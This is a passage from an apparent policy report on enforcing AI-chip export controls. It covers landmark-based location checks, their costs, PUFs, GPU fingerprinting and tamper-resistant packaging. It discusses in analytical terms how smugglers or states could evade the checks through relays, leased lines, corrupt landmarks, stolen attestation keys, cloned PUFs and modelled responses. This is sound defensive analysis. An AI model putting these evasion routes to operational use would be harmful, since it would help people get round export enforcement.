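The curve is less secure than the formula because a leased private line can be faster than an ordinary internet connection. At 30 ms, the curve rules out anything beyond 1,500 km, but light in fibre could have covered twice that distance. An unsigned implementation plan that builds on IAPS's paper would weaken the limit further by drawing the curve so that only about 95% of observations fall below it. About one ordinary connection in 20 would then exceed the limit with no deliberate effort.

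A regulator can set different limits in different places. In Australia, thousands of kilometres from China, even the strict formula should clear most chips. The calibrated curve is most useful in places such as Japan and South Korea, where the strict formula would often fail chips that are where their owners say they are, but these are also the places where an attacker gains most from beating the curve. Putting landmarks closer to the chips eases the problem, because the strict formula works better on short routes, which have less room for detours.

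### Clearing a chip and finding it

The number of landmarks needed depends heavily on what the regulator wants to prove. Based on an initial investigation, IAPS thought that at most several dozen worldwide would be enough to show that a chip is not in a restricted country. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only several each because they are far from countries such as China and Russia. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia would need one for each major city or subregion. IAPS left the exact number and positions to later work.

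Locating a chip to within about 100 km takes more landmarks. The implementation plan cites two precedents for that accuracy, one with 80 landmarks in Europe and one with 450 in the United States, but both are weaker evidence than they appear.

The European figure comes from *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021), which tested its system on Nym, a live anonymity network. About 3,500 Nym nodes ran the software and acted as landmarks for one another. Each node exchanged measurements with a random selection of others, so an attacker could not choose who measured whom. The best balance was between 40 and 80 partners per node, and adding more improved accuracy very little. The median error was 60 km on the live network and 103 km in simulations, where the system identified the right country 92% of the time. But the partners differed from node to node, so the result does not show that 80 fixed landmarks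 could cover Europe.

For the American figure, Sheng and colleagues compared three sizes of network. They calculated how far each honest machine could possibly be from its stated location:

| Landmarks | Honest machines confined to within 100 km | Honest machines confined to within 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | About 20% | About 80% |
| 37 | About 25% | About 85% |
| 450 | About 45% | About 95% |

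Even with 450 landmarks, Sheng and colleagues could place fewer than half of the machines within 100 km. These percentages are not directly comparable with the VerLoc errors, which are distances between estimated and true positions. Sheng and colleagues calculated an upper limit, so a machine with a result of 400 km may be exactly where its owner says. An upper limit is harder to make small than an error, but it is more useful against an owner who may be cheating.

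Sheng and colleagues also gave false US locations to 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico. Each had a result above 1,000 km whichever of the three networks was used, so a 1,000 km cut-off would have caught them all. It would also have wrongly rejected 20% of honest machines with 22 landmarks, 15% with 37 and 5% with 450. Raising the cut-off to 1,500 km reduced the false alarms with 450 landmarks to 2%, but let 10% of the false locations through. In this test, extra landmarks reduced the number of honest owners who would have faced an investigation, but did not catch any more cheats.

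Results for AI chips may well differ, because data centres are usually better connected than the machines used in the test. Those were RIPE Atlas measurement devices, which volunteers host, often on ordinary connections. All of the researchers worked at Witness Chain, a company that had deployed the protocol, so independent replication would be valuable.

False alarms would tend to affect whole sites, because all the chips in a building share its connections. The implementation plan recommends flagging a chip only after a pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days. This would prevent alarms caused by temporary congestion, but a site with a permanently indirect route would still fail every check. An inspector could visit such a site once to confirm that the chips are there. The regulator would then watch for changes in the chips' usual delay, which IAPS suggests as a way to notice that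 a chip has moved.

### When somebody controls a landmark

IAPS cites 2021 work by Jiang and others in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved an estimated position by about 700 km. That is more than the roughly 600 km between Qingdao in China and Seoul. In simulated attacks, Kohls and Diaz found that accuracy for honest nodes began to fall once an attacker controlled more than 20% of the network. Above 30%, the system could accept false locations.

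Sheng and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee by discarding the readings that most favour the machine. In any given direction, each landmark's reading implies a limit on how far the machine could be from its stated location. If up to *f* landmarks might be corrupt, the protocol ignores the *f* smallest limits and uses the next smallest. At least one of these *f* + 1 limits must come from an honest landmark, and an honest limit is never less than the true distance. The protocol uses the largest of the *f* + 1, so the machine cannot be further away than that.

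The proof requires that no more than *f* landmarks are corrupt and that the calibration curve never understates a distance. The 95% curve in the implementation plan breaks the second condition by design, so the full guarantee would not apply to a system that used it.

Suppose an owner registers a chip in Singapore but runs it in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. If only one landmark in Singapore times the chip, an attacker who controls that landmark can make the chip pass. With three landmarks in Singapore and a rule that ignores the smallest distance limit, the check discards the false reading. The other two landmarks give limits of at least 2,600 km, so the chip fails. To make it pass, the attacker would have to control two of the three.

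This tolerance makes the check less precise for honest owners. Imagine an honest chip in Singapore for which three landmarks give limits of 80, 300 and 900 km. Adding two more landmarks, with limits of 150 and 450 km, changes the results as follows:

| Corrupt landmarks tolerated | Result with three landmarks | Result with five landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 km | 80 km |
| One | 300 km | 150 km |
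| Two | 900 km | 300 km |

The two extra landmarks do not improve the best reading, but they halve the result when the regulator allows for one corrupt server and cut it to a third when the regulator allows for two.

An attacker might also use a corrupt landmark to make honest chips fail, by reporting delays that are too long. To tolerate *f* corrupt landmarks that may report delays either too long or too short, each site needs at least *f* + 1 honest landmarks close enough to clear its chips, or 2*f* + 1 landmarks in all. Tolerating one corrupt landmark therefore takes three nearby landmarks. A single landmark for each major city in East Asia, as IAPS suggested, would provide no redundancy. The estimate of several dozen landmarks is therefore for coverage alone, and a network that had to survive the loss of any one server might need two or three times as many.

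Tolerating corrupt landmarks is also harder on the real internet than the proof might suggest, because the proof does not establish how large the resulting limit will be. Sheng and colleagues conclude that their system withstood 2% corrupt landmarks (nine of 450) with a classification error rate of 12%. They could clear 2 to 6 percentage points more honest machines within 1,000 km by ignoring a 60-degree arc around the direction with the largest limit. For export controls, ignoring that arc would be acceptable only if it faced open ocean or permitted countries.

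Redundant landmarks do not protect the central server that combines their readings. But if each landmark signs its measurements, as in BFT-PoLoc, an auditor can repeat the calculation and detect any change to the result.

### Independent hosting and borders

Spare landmarks help only if an attacker has to corrupt each of them separately. If a vendor rents 50 landmarks from one cloud company, someone with one administrator's account there might control all of them. If the vendor spreads them evenly over five companies, a breach at one gives the attacker 10 landmarks, or 20%. In simulations by Kohls and Diaz, accuracy began to fall at about that level.

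Another reason the implementation plan recommends several providers and regions is that a large, scattered network is expensive to flood with traffic. Most such floods last only hours, so a daily check with a week's grace period would usually outlast one. The plan also favours data centres with direct connections to internet providers, since a cloud company's private network can add delay. Sheng and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in accuracy from extra landmarks to the wider range of internet providers that comes with them.

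The same plan suggests running landmarks inside trusted execution environments, which can attest to the software they run. This would make remote break-ins harder. It would help less against an attacker with physical access to the server, because researchers have already extracted attestation keys from some current server processors with cheap equipment.

The plan recommends the densest coverage near the borders between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea, but distance limits how much this helps. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so under the strict formula a chip on Taiwan's coast there needs a nearby landmark and a round trip of less than 1.3 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing takes 2 ms, the chip will fail the check however many landmarks the vendor installs. The vendor would then have to make the chip reply faster,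 or the regulator would have to rely on inspections or authenticated satellite signals.

### What the network costs

Published cost estimates conflict. IAPS estimated that the whole software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald apply the same figure to firmware development alone, and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a landmark network. They cite the IAPS paper for both figures, but the annual range does not appear in it.

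A note near the end of that paper gives the prices that IAPS had in mind, which it describes as extremely tentative. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and another $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance. For three sizes of network, those prices give:

| Landmarks | Set-up | Running cost per year | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $75,000 to $150,000 | $100,000 to $325,000 | $375,000 to $1.1 million |
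| 150 | $225,000 to $450,000 | $300,000 to $975,000 | $1.1 million to $3.4 million |
| 500 | $750,000 to $1.5 million | $1 million to $3.25 million | $3.75 million to $11.25 million |

Fifty landmarks fit IAPS's total over most of the price range, but at the upper end they leave nothing for firmware or staff. The higher estimate, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, requires many more servers or much higher prices. At IAPS's prices, $2.5 million would run at least 385 servers, and $12.5 million at least 1,900. One combination that gives exactly this range is 500 landmarks at $5,000 to $25,000 each per year. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network aimed at countries of concern could be smaller and cheaper. The range may have come from a similar calculation, but that is a guess.

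Much of the gap between IAPS's cost estimate and Avellar and Grunewald's may come from pricing different tasks. IAPS priced a network that clears chips, while a network of hundreds of landmarks could also locate many of them. The per-server prices also exclude the staff needed to monitor the network, update the calibration and deal with failed checks. A handful of engineers would probably cost more than 50 servers. A budget of $1 million to $3 million a year seems reasonable for export enforcement with some redundancy, assuming perhaps 150 landmarks and a small staff. That is well above IAPS's figure and near the bottom of Avellar and Grunewald's range.

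### Proxies, private lines and stolen keys

A gray-market smuggler's cheapest option is a commercial VPN, a service that passes traffic through a server in another country and hides the user's location from most websites. A VPN doesn't defeat location verification because its server cannot sign the challenge and has to forward it to the chip, which adds delay. Sheng and colleagues tested this with eight machines in Europe and South America, using VPN servers in Virginia and Texas to fake US locations. Without the VPN, the smallest result was about 5,000 km, far above any sensible cut-off. With it, the results rose above 9,000 km in the worst cases. The sample is small, but the increase is what one would expect from the longer route. A single honest landmark is enough to defeat a VPN. Against smugglers, the main value of a larger network is that fewer honest customers fail the check, which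 gives officials more reason to act on an alarm.

Organised networks could bribe a technician at a hosting company or break into a rented server. Redundancy works well against this because the network would have to succeed at several companies and risk exposure at each. One corrupt landmark would also report delays that did not fit those of its neighbours, which could prompt an investigation. Leased lines are harder to counter. Dense landmarks and strict limits can defeat a line that crosses hundreds of kilometres, but they work less well when the chip is just over a border.

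A state service could use its own fast links in the same way, and might control several landmarks through insiders at hosting or telephone companies. Each additional landmark adds work, but a state's budget could cover it.

Extra landmarks do not help against a stolen attestation key. An attacker can use the key to answer from another device in a permitted country, and more landmarks would only locate that device more precisely.

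## Physically unclonable functions and hardware fingerprints

Frequent checks and extra landmarks don't help against a stolen attestation key, so vendors have good reason to make the key hard to copy. Chips often store these keys in fuses, tiny links on the silicon that each hold one bit and are permanently set at the factory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes the device identity of Nvidia's confidential-computing GPUs as fused into the hardware. A fuse holds its bit for the life of the chip, even when the power is off. A chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF) instead derives its key from irregularities in its silicon, and there is no key to find while the chip is unpowered.

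Some researchers would go further and identify a chip by its physical behaviour alone, with no key. This might work on AI chips that have already been sold, but there is much less evidence that it does.

### From start-up pattern to key

The most common kind of PUF uses SRAM, the fast memory built into almost every processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit in two small circuits that hold each other's state. The circuits are designed to be identical, but manufacturing always leaves slight differences between their transistors. When the power comes on, whichever transistor starts conducting first pushes the cell to 0 or 1, and most cells settle on the same value every time. Bijnens and van der Leest (2024), in *SRAM PUF*, explain that a cell's usual starting value does not depend on its neighbours, so a block of cells starts up in a random pattern that differs from chip to chip. They work for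 Synopsys, a chip-design company that sells the technology, so their figures are a vendor's own claims.

A few cells are so evenly balanced that they can go either way. The pattern is therefore slightly different at each start, and a single wrong bit would produce a completely different key. The chip has to correct these errors, and it prepares for this once, at the factory, in a step called enrolment:

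1. The chip reads its start-up pattern, *X*.
2. It picks a random secret, *S*, and encodes it with an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that a decoder can repair mistakes.
3. It compares the encoded secret, *C*(*S*), with the pattern bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The result, *W* = *X* ⊕ *C*(*S*), is the helper data.
4. It runs *S* through a one-way function to derive its key, sends the matching public key to the vendor, and erases everything except *W*.

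Later, the chip reads a new pattern, *X*′, which is nearly the same as *X*. It combines *X*′ with the helper data *W* to get *X*′ ⊕ *W*, which is the encoded secret with an error wherever a cell has changed. The decoder corrects the errors and recovers *S*, and the chip derives the same key as before.

The helper data is not secret. It should reveal nothing useful about the key to someone who lacks the pattern, so the chip can keep it in ordinary flash memory or even in the cloud. Someone who alters it can stop the chip from recovering its key, but cannot learn the key that way. The vendor still needs a trustworthy factory, because somebody has to record which public key belongs to which chip.

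### How much error correction a key needs

The simplest code repeats each bit and takes a majority vote. Suppose a chip needs a 128-bit key and uses 15 cells for each bit, or 1,920 cells in all. If each cell has a 5% chance of differing from its enrolled value, a bit comes out wrong only when at least 8 of its 15 cells differ. The probability of that is

*q* = Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 8 to 15,

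where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cells out of 15. This comes to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The key fails if any of its 128 bits is wrong:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)¹²⁸ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

At 2.3 failures per 100,000 readings, about 23 chips in a fleet of a million would fail each time they all restarted. A 7-fold code would use only 896 cells, but about 2.4% of readings would fail, or about 24,000 chips each time the fleet restarted.

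The 5% error rate is also optimistic. Design & Reuse's *SRAM PUF*, another vendor-written account, puts the noise in deployed systems at typically under 10%, and Bijnens and van der Leest give an average of below about 15% across their tests. The same sum at higher error rates gives:

| Chance that a cell is wrong | Key failures, 7-fold code | Key failures, 15-fold code |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.0023% |
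| 10% | 30% | 0.43% |
| 15% | 79% | 7.5% |

A repetition code can cope with 15% noise, but it needs 47 copies of every bit, or 6,016 cells, to bring the failure rate below one in a million. Combining an 8-fold repetition code with a Golay code, which repairs errors across blocks of 24 bits, also brings the rate below one in a million, with 2,880 cells. *On Error Correction for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2015) proposes other combinations that are shorter, correct more errors or are easier to decode than the standard ones.

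Most errors come from the few balanced cells, although these sums assume that all cells are equally likely to fail. A chip with unusually many balanced cells would therefore fail repeatedly while other chips never did. Designers can test for unstable cells at enrolment and leave them out.

Repetition has a second weakness, which *Entropy loss in PUF-based key generation schemes* (Koeberl, Li and colleagues, 2014) calls the “repetition code pitfall”. The helper data is safe to publish only if the cells start as 0 or 1 at random, in nearly equal numbers. Suppose that 60% of a chip's cells tend to start as 1. Each secret bit has 15 bits of helper data, which match the cells' start-up values if the secret bit is 0 and are their opposites if it is 1. An attacker who sees eleven 1s among the 15 can infer, without touching the chip, that the secret bit is probably 0, with odds of about 17 to 1.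 Designers can discard cells until the remainder is balanced, but the simplest way of doing so requires more than four times as many cells.

Commercial designs account for all of this. Bijnens and van der Leest report that Synopsys gets a 256-bit key from as little as 1 kilobyte of SRAM. They put the average failure rate below one in 10¹² readings, and below one in 10⁹ even if noise rose to 25%. At one failure in 10¹² readings, a million chips restarting daily would produce one failure about every 2,700 years.

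### Area, heat and ageing

A kilobyte of SRAM has 8,192 cells, or about 49,000 transistors at the usual six per cell. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). It is also close to the reticle limit, the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. A PUF's memory would use less than 0.0001% of such a chip's transistors. Adding a million transistors for the decoder and its controls, probably a generous allowance, would bring the total to a little over 0.001%.

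The vendor might not need to add new memory. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, searched for usable start-up patterns in ordinary PC parts not advertised as containing PUFs. They found them in the shared memory of Nvidia GPUs but not in several other components. Synopsys also sells a software version of its PUF, with a minimum code size of about 6 kilobytes, that vendors can add to existing products through a firmware update. On a current AI chip, this would work only if the firmware could read some memory before anything else had written to it.

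Fuses for a 256-bit key also take up negligible area, so silicon cost hardly affects the choice. Fuses are simpler than PUFs because they read the same every time and need no decoder. But they hold the key permanently, and a factory machine often writes it in, so the vendor then has to protect that machine and everyone with access to it. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that using secure rooms for final programming and testing would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. An extra $3 is too much for a microcontroller but would hardly matter on an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

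Bijnens and van der Leest list tests from −55 to +150 °C, with supply voltages 20% above and below normal and humidity up to 80%. Data-centre GPUs stay well inside that range. Bijnens and van der Leest give no start-up time, but it need not affect the location check if the chip derives its key once, at boot, because the key is then ready before any landmark starts timing. Deriving the key afresh for each reply would expose it for less time but would lengthen every timed reply.

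Ageing is harder to rule out. A cell that holds its preferred value for years slowly loses that preference, because the transistors holding it wear more than the others. Synopsys uses a patented technique to counter this and says it can guarantee reliability over a product's lifetime. Its evidence comes from accelerated tests, which use harsh conditions to imitate years of wear. AI chips run hot and almost continuously, and a regulator couldn't tell a chip that can't recover its key from a diverted one. A vendor would therefore want test results from its own manufacturing process before making the attestation key depend on a PUF.

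### Cloning and modelling

Despite their name, physically unclonable functions (PUFs) have been cloned. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) produced a physical copy of an SRAM PUF that gave the same response as the original. They needed the equipment and skills of a specialist laboratory, and anyone doing this for a thousand chips would have to repeat the delicate work on each one.

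Bijnens and van der Leest report that dedicated security laboratories and customers' own teams attacked their company's design, the Synopsys PUF, with electron microscopes, lasers, ion beams and probes and found no weakness. They do not name the laboratories or say how long the attempts lasted. This is some evidence that an attack is difficult, but it does not show that a state laboratory would fail.

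An attacker can defeat location verification without making a physical copy. Anyone who has read the start-up pattern can combine it with the public helper data to calculate the key, then load that key into any computer. Enrolling the chip again with a new secret would not help, because the attacker could calculate the new key from the same pattern and the new helper data.

Some PUFs respond to many challenges instead of producing one key. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) calls these strong PUFs and says their main use is authentication. A typical design sends two signals along paths that the challenge selects, and the response depends on which arrives first. The vendor records a large set of challenge-response pairs before the sale and uses each pair only once. It can accept a response that is close to the recorded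 one, so the chip does not need to correct every error.

An attacker who has collected enough of these PUFs' responses can often fit a model that predicts the rest, using an ordinary computer and no laboratory. For one family of these PUFs, used with a repetition code to make a key, about 800 observed challenges and helper bits were enough to cut the uncertainty about the key to a single bit. Designers respond by running several PUFs on the same challenge and combining their outputs, which makes the response harder to model but less reliable. If four PUFs each have a 5% error rate, their combined output is wrong about 17% of the time.

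Even a PUF that nobody can clone or model protects the key only while the chip is not using it. To sign a reply, the chip must rebuild the key and hold it in its circuits, where faulty firmware could leak it or instruments could pick up traces of it. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from server processors in working machines, and a PUF would not have stopped them.

### Fingerprinting finished GPUs

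Li, Fu and Luo (2015) proposed using a GPU's natural irregularities as a PUF. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the idea to export controls. The vendor would record each chip's fingerprints before selling it. A landmark would later send the chip a challenge, time the answer and compare it with the record, so a copied key would be useless without the chip.

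The method makes a GPU's processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, race to update a shared counter. Each block reads the counter and adds one to it, so the number it reads is its place in the order. Tiny differences between blocks affect the order, and the results of many rounds make up the fingerprint. The landmark chooses a number, called a seed, that determines which thread in each block takes part and how long it waits. A new seed should therefore give a new fingerprint and make old answers useless.

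Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the function ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the vendor's record and two as later checks, then repeated the analysis with other splits. The recorded fingerprint closest to each check came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran two checks and kept the better match, this rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

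The "up to 100%" in their abstract is thus the accuracy of picking the right GPU from a list of 24 that always includes it. A regulator would instead need to know whether the chip that answered is the one it claims to be. That requires a threshold for how close a match must be, and an estimate of how often an unregistered GPU would meet it. Tee and Happel show that fingerprints from the same GPU are generally much more alike than fingerprints from different GPUs, but they set no threshold and tested no unregistered GPUs.

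Twenty-four GPUs are also too few to show how rare lookalikes are. Even if a threshold had separated all 276 pairs, the usual rule of thumb for zero failures (three divided by the number of trials) would only put the rate of chance matches below about 1%. The true rate may be far lower. But at 1%, a network with 100 spare H200s would own, on average, one that could pass for any given missing chip, and a fleet of a million would contain about 10,000 such chips.

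The interval also includes an accuracy of 98.5%, at which one round of checks on a million honest GPUs would misidentify 15,000 of them. Repeating the failed checks would correct many of these errors, but not those caused by changes in the chip itself.

### Drift, and later measurements

Tee and Happel list stability among their open questions. Nobody has shown that these fingerprints survive shipping, power cycles, temperature changes or years of use. Browser fingerprints drift, which limits how long a website can track someone. *Drawn Apart* used speed differences among a GPU's execution units to help recognise returning visitors. In a study of 2,550 devices, this lengthened the typical tracking time from 17.5 days to 28, according to Bitdefender's *Researchers discover how to use GPU based fingerprinting for user tracking*. Browser updates cause much of that drift and would not affect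 a data centre, but an export regulator needs to recognise a chip for years.

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each of an L40's 142 processing blocks takes to fetch data from the chip's large shared cache. The time varied from about 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the block and on which part of the cache held the data. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but quite different patterns across their blocks, and a classifier told them apart every time. The pattern barely changed during an hour at full load.

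The detailed timing patterns were less stable than the averages. Alpay and Başaran also trained a model to identify which block on the chip had produced a given set of timings. A model trained on an idle GPU was right only 8.5% of the time on a busy one, and retraining under load restored its accuracy to 91.4%. The model identified positions on a chip rather than individual chips, but the result suggests that a vendor would have to record fingerprints under several operating conditions.

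A sample of two GPUs is too small to show how unusual each pattern is. Alpay and Başaran think the pattern comes partly from which blocks the factory has switched off, since every L40 uses 142 of the 144 blocks in the design. There are 10,296 ways to choose two blocks out of 144, so among a million chips, about 100 on average would share each choice. If the switched-off blocks account for most of the pattern, many chips would have similar patterns.

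H200s have had little further testing. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, which Alpay also co-wrote, includes one H200 and identifies its model from the two-way split in its cache, but does not try to tell one H200 from another. Its own 100% result is for separating two different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Its most useful addition is a longer stability test, in which an RTX 5090's pattern stayed almost unchanged through six hours at full load. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in calculations, which are the same on every GPU of a model. These could expose a cheaper model passed off as an H200, but not one H200 swapped for another.

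### Measuring a fingerprint from a distance

A regulator has to measure the fingerprint over the internet, on a machine the chip's owner controls, so the owner can send back any numbers they like. A fingerprint is therefore secure only if the landmark times the response and the owner cannot produce the right numbers without running the chip.

The fingerprint check needs a time limit because the owner of a diverted chip still has the chip. Without one, he could forward the landmark's request to the real GPU in China and return a correct fingerprint, while using a stolen key on a machine in Singapore to pass the timed check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* therefore seems too confident when it claims that a fingerprint closes the gap left by relays. It measures the network delay and the fingerprint separately, so a relay could answer each check from a different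 place.

Timing the fingerprint itself is difficult because a run takes 2.9 seconds, which at 100 km per millisecond adds 290,000 km to the possible distance, more than seven times the Earth's circumference. The landmark would have to subtract the calculation time, and it could safely subtract only the shortest time that any owner could achieve. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might run the function faster by overclocking the chip or improving the code. If an owner unexpectedly cut the time by 1%, that would free 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. To keep the error to 100 km, the vendor would need to know the fastest possible run time to within about 0.03%. A much shorter test would ease the problem but would probably give a noisier fingerprint.

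The other risk is that an owner could predict the chip's responses. Alpay and Başaran found that two numbers for each processing block and two for each part of the cache reproduce 98% of the variation in their measurements. The cache pattern is therefore convenient for identifying a chip, but an owner who had measured his chip once could probably calculate convincing answers to later challenges. The race between blocks may be harder to imitate. Tee and Happel leave that question to future red-teaming and suggest that vendors develop several fingerprinting functions and hold some in reserve, so that an owner could never be sure which one the next challenge would use.

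Each seed needs an entry in the vendor's records. Checking a GPU daily for five years, with a fresh seed each time, takes 1,825 seeds, and recording eight runs for each seed would occupy every GPU for about 12 hours before sale. The vendor must then keep the records secret, because anyone who steals them can answer the challenges. MIT AI Hardware Program (2026) describes this reliance on a third party's server as a general weakness of fingerprint schemes. MIT engineers have developed a way to avoid this reliance, but it requires changing how the chips are made.

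Chips already abroad have no such records. This weakens the best argument for fingerprinting, that it needs only software and so could cover GPUs not designed for location checks. The vendor would have to record the fingerprints where the chips are now, and would need an inspector or a working attestation key to identify each chip. Older GPUs such as the A100, for which Nvidia's monitoring service offers no attestation, would gain the most from a fingerprint, but only an inspector could identify them.

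### What each tier would face

A PUF adds very little protection against a gray-market smuggler, who could not read a key out of fuses anyway. Fingerprints might reveal swapped serial numbers or cheaper substitute cards, but ordinary attestation already detects both. At this tier, a PUF is worth having mainly if the vendor wants it for other reasons, such as keeping keys away from factory staff.

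An organised network could pay a laboratory to read stored keys from chips that are switched off. A PUF prevents this, so the network would have to attack a running chip, which takes more skill and may damage expensive hardware. A PUF does not help if the network finds a firmware flaw that reveals the key after the chip has rebuilt it. Such a flaw could be a class break, since every chip of that type runs the same firmware. A timed fingerprint would be a better defence against any key theft, because the network would still need the original GPU near the landmark, but no one has yet built one that is fast and consistent enough.

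A state service has the kind of laboratory needed to clone an SRAM PUF, as researchers did in 2013, and its engineers could spend months learning to imitate a fingerprint. It would have to repeat the physical work on every chip, which would slow it down and might be prohibitive for tens of thousands of GPUs. Some designers extend the PUF to the enclosure around a chip, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. But neither a PUF nor a fingerprint shows where a chip is, and a state that keeps its GPUs off the internet has no need to clone either.

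## Tamper-resistant packaging

A PUF does not protect the attestation key while the chip is running, and the owner of an exported chip has unlimited time to attack it in private. Tamper-resistant packaging either keeps the owner from reaching the circuits that handle the key or destroys the key before the owner reaches them.

A GPU whose attestation key has been destroyed can still train a model, unless the vendor has designed it not to run without the key. The regulator sees only another chip that has stopped responding. Tamper-resistant packaging makes a passing result more trustworthy, but by itself it does not recover a diverted chip or make it useless.

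### Four kinds of protection

The options, from cheapest to dearest, are:

| Protection | What it senses | Power source | What happens on a trigger | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and coatings | Nothing, but damage stays visible | None | Nothing until someone inspects it | Evidence that nobody has opened the device |
| On-die shield and sensors | Broken wires, light, abnormal voltage or temperature | The chip's own supply | The chip resets, clears its keys or disables itself | The circuits under the shield |
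| Hardened security block | The same, around one small part of the chip | The chip's own supply | The block clears its keys and refuses to sign | The attestation key and the circuit that uses it |
| Sealed enclosure | Penetration from any side, abnormal voltage or temperature | A battery when the mains is off | The enclosure erases the keys | Everything inside, including links between chips |

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) notes that tamper evidence, such as a seal, does not obstruct an attacker and works only when an honest party examines the device. BIS has few inspectors, so a seal on an exported server might never be examined. Plain stickers are also easy to copy, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly showed. To detect a copy, an inspector would need a seal with a pattern that is hard to reproduce and a factory record to compare it with.

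Smart cards have long used on-die shields, which are meshes of fine wires in the upper layers of the chip. The chip sends signals through the wires and reacts if they come back changed. The shield works only while the chip has power, and it doesn't cover every surface. Staat and colleagues cite 2013 work in which Helfmeier and several co-workers bypassed the tamper detection on integrated circuits.

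A hardened security block applies the same protection to a smaller area. The block is a separate processor on the die, with its own memory, that signs messages without passing the key to the rest of the chip. The security modules on current Nvidia and AMD chips have a similar role, but their designers may not have planned for attacks by a well-resourced owner, as CNAS warned of commercial security features.

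Both of these leave the surrounding circuit board exposed. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), point out that protection inside one chip does not protect external memory or power regulators, and that many physical attacks need direct access to the board, which an enclosure blocks.

### What the FIPS levels require

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. It takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and sets four levels of physical security. In outline:

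- **Level 1** asks for ordinary production-quality parts.
- **Level 2** adds tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating.
- **Level 3** adds a strong case, and the device must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover.
- **Level 4** requires the device to detect penetration from any direction and erase its keys. It must also protect itself when temperature or voltage leaves the normal range.

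Seals and coatings therefore correspond roughly to level 2, and a full enclosure to level 4. Shields and security blocks have no fixed place on the scale, because a vendor can submit either a single chip or a whole device for certification. The certificate covers only what is inside the boundary the vendor chose.

Devices at the same level can differ greatly. IBM's level 4 modules use a dense wire mesh, with gaps of at most 0.3 mm between tracks on the most sensitive layer. HP's Atalla module also reached level 4, with tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart. Amazon's key-management appliance has level 3 physical security under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. According to Staat and colleagues, its documents describe a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that erases the keys.

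HP also certified that module at level 3. The only apparent difference Immler and colleagues found was that the level 4 version erases its keys when the temperature leaves a set range. A buyer can learn from the level which features a module has, but not how much work it would take to bypass them.

### IBM's sealed coprocessors

IBM's 4758 secure coprocessor, a card that banks put in their servers to handle PINs and keys, was an early model for this kind of protection. Staat and colleagues report that Ross Anderson analysed it and found that it gave good security against physical attack. Its successors, the 4765 and 4767, work on the same principle, and Immler and colleagues describe the 4765 in some detail:

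1. A flexible plastic envelope wraps the circuit board on every side. Conductive tracks run back and forth across it on four layers, leaving no visible gaps. The layout varies from card to card, so a map of one does not fit the next.
2. Opaque resin holds the envelope in place and is hard to remove with tools or solvents.
3. A circuit inside continuously measures the resistance of the tracks. Further sensors watch for light inside the case and, on the 4767, for abnormal voltage and temperature.
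4. The keys sit in volatile memory, which holds data only while it has power. A battery supplies it when the server is off. If a track breaks, the circuit erases the memory.

The battery causes most of the practical trouble. IBM has to arm the circuit at the factory and keep it running during shipping, when heat, cold and vibration can be more extreme than in a computer room and set off a false alarm. Vendors therefore usually send such cards by priority freight in insulated boxes with gel packs. The 4765 is specified to operate only between +10 and +35 °C. If the battery runs flat in storage, the card loses its keys and nobody can be sure it is still intact.

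A bank that buys a few cards can tolerate this shipping problem, but it is harder for an AI chip vendor that ships hundreds of thousands of accelerators, some of which wait in warehouses for months. Arming the enclosure only after installation would avoid the problem but leave the chip unprotected before then, when diversion is easiest.

The envelope is expensive to make. Staat and colleagues describe the manufacture of IBM's modules as a series of intricate steps with intensive quality control. Immler and colleagues add that manufacture relies on specialised technology, which creates a risk of depending on a single supplier. They also report that manufacturers have discontinued this once common type of mesh cover and envelope.

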